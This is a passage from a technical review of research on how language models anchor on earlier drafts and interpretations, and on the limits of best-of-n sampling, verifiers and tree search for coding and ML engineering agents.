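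| Clarified version first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Spreading the information over a dialogue lowered scores by 4 to 7 points even when the clarified version came first. Starting with the ambiguous request lowered them by another 7 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied the explicit constraints about equally often in all three conditions (around 74%), even as it failed the task as a whole more often. This would be expected if the model added new requirements to an old interpretation, although Lin and colleagues do not rule out other order effects, such as a bias towards recent text.

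The judge also scored how strongly the final answer retained traces of the abandoned reading. When the ambiguous request came first, the mean score was 0.125 in writing, 0.141 in planning and 0.256 in coding. The scale is graded and goes above 1, so these scores are not the proportions of answers that had traces.

Code is harder to correct because its parts depend on each other. Suppose the user of the gap program explains that the list mixes readings from several weather stations and that each station needs its own answer. The draft takes a list of times, with nowhere to record which station sent them. It returns a single number, and any code that calls it relies on that format. A correction has to change the input, the calculation, the output and the callers together. If a model edits only the lines closest to the complaint, the rest of the code still follows the old interpretation. In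 a memo, a writer can usually fix the tone of one paragraph without breaking the next. But the coding tasks were also the hardest, with 24.4% success against 69.3% for writing, so general difficulty may explain part of the difference.

A model can agree with a correction without carrying it out. In coding, the models acknowledged the clarification in 93.5% of cases but changed their behaviour in 86.4%. In writing, by contrast, they revised more often than they acknowledged the clarification.

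Lin and colleagues then tried an explicit rollback, telling the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the mean score for traces fell from 0.100 to zero. Both success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts per condition, or 7 successes against 11, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Almost three quarters of the answers still failed after the rollback, when no measured traces remained, so most of these failures must have had another cause.

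When a model asks for clarification also matters. In another small comparison, models that answered the ambiguous request directly had a mean trace score of 1.20. Asking for clarification first reduced it to 0.40, and asking first and then writing the answer from scratch reduced it to zero. Replacing the dialogue with a running summary raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also raised the trace score from 0.177 to 0.228. In a separate check, 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled.

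### How much of the history to discard

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether removing all of a model's earlier replies would improve its final answer, using five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

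They then selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it got the full task in one message, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the harm done by individual replies, because each conversation had about six replies to test, and some conversations chosen for going badly would have gone better on any rerun. But most replacements changed nothing, which suggests that the harm comes from particular replies and that deleting the whole history would also remove useful work.

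Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to find the harmful part. Their system, Loci, stores each of the assistant's conclusions as a constraint on the possible answers. If a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", every flight it proposes will be wrong, and the user's refusal does not reveal why. Loci estimates how probable each candidate flight is, allowing for mistaken constraints, and scores a constraint by the total probability of the candidates it excludes:

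score of constraint i = sum of b(x) over every candidate x that i excludes

Here b(x) is the probability that x is what the user wants. If flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.7, the mistaken constraint scores 0.7. Loci drops constraints with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores and keeps the rest. In free-form conversations, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the strongest alternative. The method requires a finite list of candidate answers, such as the flights in a search, which most programming tasks lack.

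### Revising a draft or solving the problem again

A revised answer can be better than the draft without owing anything to it, because the model may have solved the problem again from the beginning. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separate the two possibilities by having one model write a draft and another review it. They measure accuracy under four conditions:

- x₁: the first model answers alone.
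- x₂: the second model reviews and improves the first model's draft.
- x₃: the second model answers directly, without a draft.
- x₄: the second model receives the same review instructions as in x₂, but with an empty scaffold in place of the draft.

For code, the scaffold is a valid Python stub that does nothing, such as a main function containing only `pass`. The total gain from review is then a sum of three parts:

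x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The three differences measure the gain from using another model, the effect of the review instructions and the scaffold, and the effect of the draft's content. The comparison of x₂ with x₄ is a version of the changed-draft test. The researchers used 1,054 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks, with the stronger model of each pair as the reviewer:

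| Condition | GPT-5 mini reviews Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash reviews GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft alone (x₁) | 50.6% | 28.5% |
| Review of the draft (x₂) | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| Direct answer (x₃) | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| Review of an empty scaffold (x₄) | 87.0% | 86.0% |

Revision improved on the drafts by 33 points in one pair and 50 in the other, but both reviewers scored higher when the draft was empty. In the second pair, the reviewer solved 127 problems only from the empty scaffold and 44 only from the real draft. In the first pair, the draft's content lowered the reviewer's score by 0.6 points on easy problems, 3.4 on medium ones and 5.1 on hard ones.

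This is some of the clearest evidence of anchoring in code, because if the same model does better without the draft's content, the draft's quality cannot justify its influence. Ning and colleagues attribute the harm to decisions in a weak draft, such as how it reads its input and how it divides the work between functions. The reviewer keeps those decisions when it repairs the program, even when it could have written a better program by itself.

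The large benefit of an empty scaffold is harder to explain. Ning and colleagues suggest that it turns the task into a repair job, which makes the reviewer more likely to produce a complete program that handles input and output correctly. Their direct-answer condition differs from the scaffold condition in both its instructions and the stub, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A condition with review instructions but no stub would have helped. Revising a weak draft beats a direct answer by 23 and 35 points but loses to a fresh attempt under review instructions, so the verdict on revision depends on the comparison. The conditions were not matched for budget, so they do not settle whether revision or repeated sampling uses a given budget better.

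Weak drafts did no clear harm on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the content of the drafts changed scores by +4.5 points for one model pair and −3.0 for the other, and neither effect differed significantly from zero. The stronger model mostly answered the question again. A draft made up of an answer letter and two short reasons has far less structure to keep than a program does.

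Ning and colleagues also had the weaker model review the stronger one's draft. The draft's content now helped by 3.2 and 25.1 points over the empty scaffold in code, and by 14.6 and 26.8 points on GPQA. But this only means that the weaker model did better with the draft than without it. Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.9% of the GPQA questions correctly, and only 57.6% were right after GPT-4o mini revised its answers. In code, the weaker reviewers raised accuracy from 59.5% to 64.6% in one pair and from 43.7% to 51.6% in the other. A strong draft therefore helps a reviewer that would do worse alone, but leaving the draft as it is may be better still.

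This experiment did not test the ordinary revision loop, in which the same model drafts and reviews. On problems near the limit of the model's ability, its own failed draft may have much the same effect as the weak drafts here.

### Feedback that reaches the approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *REFINEBENCH*, compare revision with and without specific feedback on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. One setting lets the model revise without any feedback, and the other names the checklist items that its last answer failed. These are the pass rates for the first answer and after five turns:

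| Model | First answer | No feedback | Failed items named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The larger models could make the changes once they were told what to change. But the gap between revising with and without feedback exaggerates how poorly they find their own errors, because the feedback comes from the same checklist that determines the grade. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without marking the failed items, it reached 75.8%, which closed about 70% of that gap. On open-ended questions, much of the models' difficulty came from not having the grading criteria.

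When the feedback covered only half of the checklist, models fixed those items but still struggled with the others. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 69.7% shorter after its first turn. In one example, by the third turn it was mainly checking that its answer was consistent. Such a check will not expose a mistaken interpretation if everything in the answer follows from it.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted an error in each of a set of good answers, for instance by reversing a condition or leaving out an essential detail, and asked models to improve the answers with varying amounts of feedback. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors without feedback, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, 92.8% when told what the problem was and 95.6% when also told the remedy. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures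 were 49.2%, 59.5%, 65.9% and 80.8%. Feedback also shifted the edits from style towards content. A strong model can evidently find most small errors without help, but these were isolated faults in otherwise sound answers, so the result may not extend to a wrong approach, which affects the whole answer.

Model judges are poor at detecting such repairs. For cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a stronger model to compare the repaired version with the unrepaired one. It chose the repaired version just 54.6% of the time. A loop that keeps the version a judge rates higher could therefore discard a real correction for a more polished text. This weakness is also a reason to be careful with the high scores Gemini gave the revised abstracts.

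Even precise feedback sometimes fails to get a model to correct its answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten further chances to correct wrong answers, with comments from a second model that had the right answer. On problems from the 2024 AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with these comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But even the best models stopped 15% to 25% short of what the comments should have made possible. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had rejected them. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may respond better to feedback.

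For the gap program, "improve this" will probably produce better names and more comments. "A test failed" starts a search for the fault but may end in a patch. "Readings at 0, 10, 5 should give 5" contradicts the assumption about time order, though a model could still satisfy it with a special case. The most promising message is "readings can arrive late, so drop the assumption that the list is in order and write the function again", but whoever writes it must know which assumption is wrong. The studies support naming the false assumption much better than they support requesting a rewrite, since the evidence for rewriting comes mainly from the small rollback test and from the harm that weak drafts did in code. None of the studies directly measured how often feedback changes the approach, and a model can satisfy many checklist items by adding a paragraph.

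## Why many samples can share one mistake in best-of-n

In best-of-n, the model writes each attempt without the others in its context, so one attempt cannot anchor the next. But all n attempts come from the same model and prompt, so they are independent draws from the same distribution. If programs that sort the readings make up 5% of that distribution, each attempt at the gap program has a 5% chance of sorting them, however many attempts came before it. When a faulty approach has nearly all the probability, most samples will contain the same mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it.

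### How much the samples vary

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) drew 50 solutions from each of 24 models for each of 1,000 competitive programming problems. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct algorithms in a set and ranges from 1, if all the solutions are identical, to the size of the set, if none resemble each other. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. Human solutions scored 14.27, although there were typically only about 25 per problem. The human solutions came from many different programmers, while each model's score is based only on its own solutions.

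Mathematical solutions are similarly repetitive. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to group correct solutions by approach, on 469 problems that each had at least three workable approaches. Sixteen correct solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, covered 1.96 approaches on average. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the average fell to 1.76, even though the model's accuracy on a single attempt nearly doubled. Rephrasing can also hide this repetition in standard measures, which sometimes rated two reworded solutions with the same approach as further apart than two solutions with different approaches.

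*Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme case, a puzzle in which the numbers 2, 2, 4 and 6 must make 24. The puzzle has five kinds of solution, including (4 + 2) × (6 − 2), but a search designed to find varied solutions produced 16 answers that were all 6 × 4 + 2 − 2. More sampling usually finds something new, but less each time. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), four models together used 144 distinct strategies on 20 mathematics problems. A second run brought the total to 167 and a third to 177.

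Correct solutions can share an approach harmlessly, so a more relevant measure of shared errors is how often wrong answers coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures the chance that two randomly picked wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If six of eight attempts are wrong, and four of those give 10 while two give 15, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, and in all ten comparisons wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning switched on than off. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

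Taking the most common answer works best when errors are scattered, and a vote is less useful when many samples share the same error. A reasoning model makes fewer errors, but a larger share of those that remain are shared. Reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded from 36.9% to 13.6%, which roughly cancelled the effect of the more concentrated errors. Samples can also repeat errors of fact. In a small audit of trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that all three extra samples supported the original error in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for Claude Sonnet.

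### How far selection can move the result

Selection changes which answers are likely to come out of the process. If π(y) is the probability that a single attempt produces answer y, and πₙ(y) the probability that best-of-n returns it, the usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over y of πₙ(y) × ln(πₙ(y) / π(y))

This is the average, over the answers that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made them. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that, whatever the scorer prefers,

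KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. It grows with the logarithm of n, so it is only 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as the exact divergence, can overstate it. Their example is a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n samples, as with long programs.

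A related limit is easier to apply. The result is one of the n draws, so if a single draw has some property with probability q, the result has it with probability at most nq. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences, and this limit corresponds to an extreme member of that family. If only one attempt in 1,000 uses the right approach, best-of-16 will return that approach at most 1.6% of the time, even with a scorer that always recognises it. If the model never produces the approach, best-of-n cannot return it.

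However, a small divergence can be a large improvement. If an approach appears in 20% of attempts, best-of-16 with a perfect scorer returns it 97% of the time. A divergence close to the limit also doesn't show that the approach has changed. Programs that differ only in variable names count as different answers, so a scorer that gives higher scores to shorter names could push the divergence almost to the 1.84-nat limit without making sorting any more common.

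### Tasks on which every attempt fails

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Coverage is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1, twenty attempts give 88% coverage. But if 0.1 is the average over a set of tasks, half with p = 0.2 and half with p = 0, twenty attempts solve 99% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% of the whole set. Coverage is lower because the failures are concentrated on the same tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as n grows, coverage approaches the share of tasks with p above zero, so in this example it never passes 50%.

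It is hard to tell a task with p = 0 from one where success is rare. At p = 0.01, there is an 82% chance that twenty attempts all fail. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when no attempt succeeds, the standard estimate of p and its estimated standard error are both zero, which can make an uncertain result look certain.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, October 2026) measured this effect on real tasks, using published samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition mathematics problems. The average success rate was 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of attempts, the model solved 98% of the problems at least once. Majority voting's accuracy stayed near 43%, because a correct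 answer that appears once in a thousand attempts cannot win a vote.

Different models often fail on the same problems too. The per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Splitting the attempts between the two models added 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures were independent. These are old, small models, but software agents also share failures. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, all 175 agents failed to resolve the same 26.

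Eight attempts at a hard problem can all fail, each through a different mistake. Low coverage shows that the model rarely produces a correct answer, but finding out whether the failures have a common cause requires reading the answers.

### A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers

Coverage assumes that the verifier recognises a correct answer. Suppose instead that it accepts a share τ of correct candidates and a share f of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted candidate is correct is

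pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.05, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. The verifier judges 90% of correct candidates and 90% of wrong ones accurately, but 95% of all candidates are wrong, so wrong candidates make up about two thirds of those it accepts.

Iyengar calculates the result for a system that submits one accepted candidate at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects every candidate. The verifier accepts 14% of all candidates in this example, so the chance of submitting a correct answer is 0.32 × (1 − 0.86ⁿ).

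| Attempts | At least one is correct | System submits a correct answer | System submits a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 34% | 23% | 48% |
| 16 | 56% | 29% | 62% |
| 64 | 96% | 32% | 68% |

At least one of 64 attempts is almost always correct, but the system still submits a wrong answer about two thirds of the time. More attempts cannot raise its success rate above 32%.

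In this model, the reliability of an accepted answer to a single task does not depend on n, and stays at 32% whether the system makes one attempt or 64. Across many tasks, though, accepted answers become less reliable as n grows, because the extra attempts mostly produce acceptances on hard tasks, where p is low. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this for mathematics problems used in training. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% to be wrong when two attempts had been enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models that checked the same answers judged fewer to be wrong, 24.4% and 12.6% in the last group.

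Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one, and for them more attempts can lower accuracy even on a single task. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a scorer that gives correct answers a higher average score but wrong answers a wider spread. With few attempts, the averages matter most and selection helps. With many, the winner comes from the extreme top of the scores, where wrong answers eventually dominate. If the scores are normally distributed with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, the two sides draw level at roughly

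n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, this gives about 23 attempts. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.2 raises the number to about 270,000. The turning point is so sensitive to the score distribution that a fixed n chosen for one task could be harmful on another.

A verifier's error rate also depends on which model's answers it checks. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The stronger model's mistakes are probably in rarer cases that the original tests don't cover. A test suite that was adequate for last year's model may therefore miss a much larger share of a newer model's errors.

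### Candidates and tests with the same false premise

When a model writes both the programs and the tests from the same prompt, a false statement in the prompt can affect both. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted misleading sentences into programming tasks without changing what a correct program had to do. Five models, the newest from 2024, wrote 64 programs for each task. For the main results, a model also wrote tests from the same prompt, and the system kept the program that did best on them.

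For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the false premise lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 83.7% to 69.4%. Selecting from 64 programs raised it only to 72.0%. The 64 programs included a correct one on 84.0% of tasks, so the system chose a wrong program when a correct one was available on 12% of all tasks. Without the false premise, that happened on 4.7%.

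One of the misleading statements was that the input lists were sorted, much like the assumption in the gap program. The winning program relied on that order and stopped checking a list too early. None of the model's tests used an unsorted list, so none exposed the fault. The 64 programs included a correct one that checked every element, but it scored lower.

To find out how much of the damage came through the tests, He and colleagues kept the same programs and removed the false premise only from the prompt for writing tests. The system then overlooked fewer correct programs. They also compared several remedies on a smaller Qwen model, which started with a success rate of 77.0%. Generating more tests from the misleading prompt raised that rate by 1.0 point, while generating more programs lowered it by 0.4. A separate robustness check that did not rely on the premise raised it by 4.7 points,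 or 5.4 with a larger budget. These results show why a larger sample cannot be relied on to correct a false premise, but not how often real requests contain one, because the researchers planted the premises.

### Repeated checks and effective sample size

Asking several judges about each answer helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The relative increase was twice as large for wrong answers, and the success rate of the whole system hardly changed.

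On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, the system's success rate rose by 4.8 points. In general, repeated checking makes an accepted answer less reliable when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. A developer can test for this with a small set of answers whose correctness is known.

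Statisticians describe the loss from correlated observations with an effective sample size. If every pair among k observations has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 0 this is k, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. As k grows it approaches 1/ρ, so even a modest correlation sets a low ceiling.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, applied the formula to 24,998 groups of eight answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote each group in response to one mathematics question. The correlation of verifier errors within a group was 0.530, which gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530), or 1.70. Eight answers therefore gave about as much information about the verifier's error rate as 1.7 independent answers would. At the same correlation, a thousand answers would give less information than 1.9 independent ones.

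This correlation is between the verifier's errors, not errors in the answers themselves. The verifier makes eight errors if it rejects eight correct answers because it cannot parse their notation, but none if it rejects eight wrong answers. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached and 0.69 for answers with square roots, which suggests that shared notation is part of the cause. Xin also pooled questions of varying difficulty, which can create a correlation by itself.

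The same formula can describe the answers' errors, with a different ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it for majority voting in a mathematics competition, where a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of different attempts would make eight attempts equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Agreement among the eight would then be weaker evidence than if their errors were independent. The formula is less useful for coverage, because one correct attempt is enough for a perfect verifier, even if the others all agree on a wrong answer.

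### Refining the winner

Many systems generate several drafts, choose the best and then revise it. Revision starts from that single draft, without the alternatives, so anchoring becomes possible again. In the example with a 5% success rate and 16 attempts, at least one draft is correct in 56% of runs, but selection passes on a correct one in only 29%. In another 27%, the system produces a correct draft but discards it. The revision loop then has to find the answer again, often with a wrong draft in its context. Ning and colleagues found that a weak draft can lower a reviewer's success in code.

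Best-of-n also chooses a draft by its current quality, ignoring how much each draft could improve. If every test list is already in time order, the fastest of the eight gap programs can win because it does not sort, and every later revision will start from that program. It would be safer to keep one draft of each distinct approach until the system has tested them on harder cases. Tree search can keep these alternatives available, and researchers have compared it with best-of-n on machine learning tasks.

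*Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) combines selection and refinement at every step. The model is shown its best and worst attempts so far and asked for a better one, which replaces the best only if it scores higher. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash to turn sketches of web pages into code, and compared the layout of the results with the intended pages. Their method scored 24.8 with two attempts and 26.8 with six, while best-of-n scored 21.5 and 25.8. At a very low temperature, where separate samples are nearly identical, best-of-n stopped improving after two attempts, but their method continued to improve. Feedback on earlier attempts can therefore add variation when sampling produces little.

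The layout score both selected the attempts and measured the results, so the method's advantage might be smaller on an independent measure. The acceptance rule protects the best draft from harmful revisions, but it also rejects any new approach whose first version scores lower, even if a few repairs would make it better.

Revising a draft does not always work better than drawing independent samples, even though those samples can share a mistake. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared seven methods, including two well-known revision loops, with repeated sampling and majority voting on small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When given the same number of tokens, none of the seven beat repeated sampling in any of the four settings.

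## How much the starting solution decides in tree search

How often a tree search returns to a weaker draft depends on the rule that picks which solution to extend. Most comparisons of these rules come from machine learning engineering, where each solution is a program that trains a predictive model on supplied data and reports how well the model does.

### From drafts to submission

Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMind*, describe a typical search of this kind. Suppose the task is to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails. Each solution in the tree consists of a written plan, a Python program, the program's output and a validation score, which here is the model's accuracy on labelled photographs that the program held back from training. The search runs as follows:

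1. Until the tree holds a set number of drafts, the model writes new ones, each without building on the others.
2. After that, every step begins with a random draw. With a fixed probability, the search picks a program that crashed and asks the model to repair it. It gives up on a program after a set number of failed repairs.
3. Otherwise, the search improves a program that works. It usually picks the one with the best validation score, but sometimes a random one.
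4. The system runs the new program and adds it to the tree as a child of the one it came from.
5. When time runs out, the system submits the solution with the best validation score.

Complicated programs are more likely to crash on their first run, so the repairs in step 2 give ambitious drafts another chance to run. The random choice in step 3 helps less when a draft works but scores poorly. If the search picks the best program 80% of the time and the tree holds 20 working programs, each weaker one is the parent in only 1% of improvement steps. AIDE, as Zou and colleagues describe it, doesn't choose randomly and always improves the working program with the best score, so a working draft that is behind when drafting ends never gets developed.

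### How an early lead starves the other branches

Upper-confidence rules are meant to prevent this by giving a bonus to solutions that the search has neglected. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, use a version called UCB1, which computes a priority for every solution in the tree and extends the one with the highest:

priority = r / (N − 1) + 0.75 × √(ln(N + 1) / (k + 1))

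N is the number of solutions in the tree and k is the number of children this solution already has. The value r is the number of solutions in the tree that score lower than the best score among this solution and all its descendants. The first term rewards success, and the second shrinks as a solution gains children.

Suppose the search begins with three drafts, A, B and C, which score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. It extends A, and the child A1 scores 0.81. It then extends A1, and A2 scores 0.82. The priorities develop like this:

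| | Three drafts | After A1 | After A2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest solution in A's branch | 1.88 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Each success in A's branch lowers B's priority by adding another solution that outranks it. The bonus for neglect grows too slowly to make up for this. It is also the same for all solutions without children, so among those, the one with the higher score always has the higher priority. As long as A's branch contains a childless solution that scores above 0.78, the search does not select B. If the three attempts after A1 had instead scored 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, the search would have selected B for the first time after the third.

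The rule uses ranks, so a lead of 0.001 would have had the same effect as the lead of 0.02. The wait does harm only if B's approach would eventually have overtaken A's, which can't be determined without spending steps on B.

### Where the first drafts come from

Even separate drafts may all follow the model's preferences. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *MLE-STAR* that AIDE mostly used ResNet, a 2015 network design, for image classification. They also saw language models propose logistic regression, a simple statistical method, for detecting toxic comments.

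The MLE-STAR system combines several models in one starting solution. It searches the web for four suitable models, writes and scores a program for each, and starts from the best. It then adds the others from best to worst, averaging their predictions, until the validation score stops rising. To refine the merged program, it disables or alters parts to find the one that most affects performance. It then tries several rewrites of that part and keeps the best one if it improves on the current version.

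With Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of attempts at 22 past Kaggle machine learning competitions, compared with 25.8% for AIDE using the same model. MLE-STAR still reached 37.9% without its final step, which combines two finished solutions. The two systems also refine their programs differently, so the better start may explain only part of the gap.

Merging protects a search against choosing the wrong model, but every later version then keeps the merged program's other mistakes. In a competition to predict material properties, the first script read only the main table and ignored the supplied files on crystal geometry. MLE-STAR runs a separate check for unused data before refinement, which caught the omission. The final error was 0.0559 with the check and 0.0591 without it.

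AutoMind keeps its drafts separate but bases them on retrieved research papers. It also consults forum posts about other competitions when improving a program. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, it beat 41% of human participants on average across 15 competitions, compared with 33% without the papers and posts and 36% for AIDE. Without that material, several separate drafts therefore gave no advantage over AIDE. In a competition about which molecules bind to certain proteins, the papers led AutoMind to use a pair of convolutional networks. Without them, it used a simple network fed with summary statistics and scored 0.19 instead of 0.39. Luo and colleagues removed the papers and forum posts together, so they cannot say how much of the benefit came from better drafts and how much from better improvements.

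### Six agents that start from the same code

FML-bench, the benchmark by Zou and colleagues, compares search rules much more directly. Each of its 18 research tasks supplies a working baseline program for the agent to improve, so all runs on a task start from the same code. Six agents attempted every task in three rounds of 100 steps, where a step is one run of the validation command. All of them used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and differed only in their search rules, prompts and memory. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end of a run, the version with the best validation score went through a single test on held-out data:

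improvement = (test result − baseline result) / (best possible result − worst possible result)

Negative values count as zero. In one task, for example, which was to train an image classifier across many separate devices, the baseline's accuracy was 45.3%. An improvement of 0.277, the best average for that task, corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%.

| Agent | Search rule | Mean improvement | Reach | Families per 100 valid steps |
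| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 140 | 4.7 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy climbing from one program | 0.192 | 111 | 3.4 |
| AIDE | Tree search from several drafts | 0.178 | 73 | 3.6 |
| OpenEvolve | Program evolution | 0.151 | 42 | 8.0 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of experiments | 0.132 | 123 | 6.3 |
| AIRA | Tree search with an upper-confidence rule | 0.132 | 71 | 4.1 |

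Autoresearch has the simplest rule, keeping one program and accepting a change only if the validation score rises. The AI Scientist v2 maintains a tree and a journal of past experiments, yet the two agents finished 0.001 apart, a difference far smaller than the variation between rounds. On one continual learning task, for example, The AI Scientist v2 had a mean improvement of 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339.

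Single tasks also strongly affect the averages. One task was to make it harder to tell which examples a model had been trained on. Autoresearch averaged 0.575 on it and OpenEvolve averaged 0.032, and that difference accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap between their overall means.

Zou and colleagues explain the near tie by how densely each task is packed with opportunities for improvement. They measured density by dividing the gains that agents made on a task by how far their code had moved from the baseline, then split the tasks at the median. Autoresearch did best on the nine dense tasks, with a mean improvement of 0.349. On the nine sparse tasks its mean was 0.035, below The AI Scientist v2 at 0.067 and OpenEvolve at 0.062. Autoresearch climbs greedily, so it wastes few steps when small changes often help, but its strict acceptance rule can leave it stuck when they rarely do.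 On a sparse task about training an image model without labels, it gained 0.003, compared with 0.113 for The AI Scientist v2.

This explanation is plausible but partly circular. The density comes from the agents' own results, so a task they did well on is more likely to count as dense.

### An agent that broadens its search when it stalls

To test the explanation, Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch, which starts with greedy hill climbing. When its best normalised validation score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it switches to starting up to three branches from the best programs so far and working on them in turn. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from those in the other branches, not just different settings.

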